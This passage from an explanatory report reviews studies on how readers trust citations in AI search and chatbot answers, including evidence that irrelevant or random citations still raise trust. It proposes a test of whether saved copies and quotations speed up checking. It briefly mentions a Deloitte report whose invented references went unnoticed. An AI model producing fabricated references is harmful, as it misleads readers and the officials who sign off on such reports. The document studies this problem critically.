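Readers seem to like citations whether or not they support the claims they are attached to. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from users comparing two anonymous answers from AI search systems. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each citation supported its claim. The link with users' preferences was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273) as for supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, and answers with many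 citations may appeal to readers for other reasons, such as their length or the range of points they cover.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reported an experiment in which adding citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers, even when the citations were random. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Checking therefore protects readers, but only 42.1% of the 197 participants who saw citations checked at least one.

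Publishers shouldn't rely on readers to check citations. These studies cover short answers, and someone who must sign off a government report has more reason to check. But Deloitte's invented references went unnoticed until an outside academic recognised a colleague's name.

### Whether saved files and quotations save time

A reader with only a link must open the page, hope it hasn't changed, and search it for the evidence. A saved copy protects against changes to the page, and an exact quotation removes the need to search. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) presents an interface built on this idea. It shows excerpts from the source in steps, so a reader can stop once the evidence is clear.

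Keeping saved files and exact quotations probably makes checking citations faster, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of this. The closest result is from Niwa and colleagues, whose models scored higher when given the deciding passage, but that result concerns accuracy, not speed.

A simple, direct test would have two groups of people check the same claims, one with web links and the other with quotations and saved files. Researchers would record how long each group took and how many mistakes it made. Some of the claims should come with a genuine quotation that leaves out a caveat, because a person who reads only the quotation will check these claims quickly and get them wrong.
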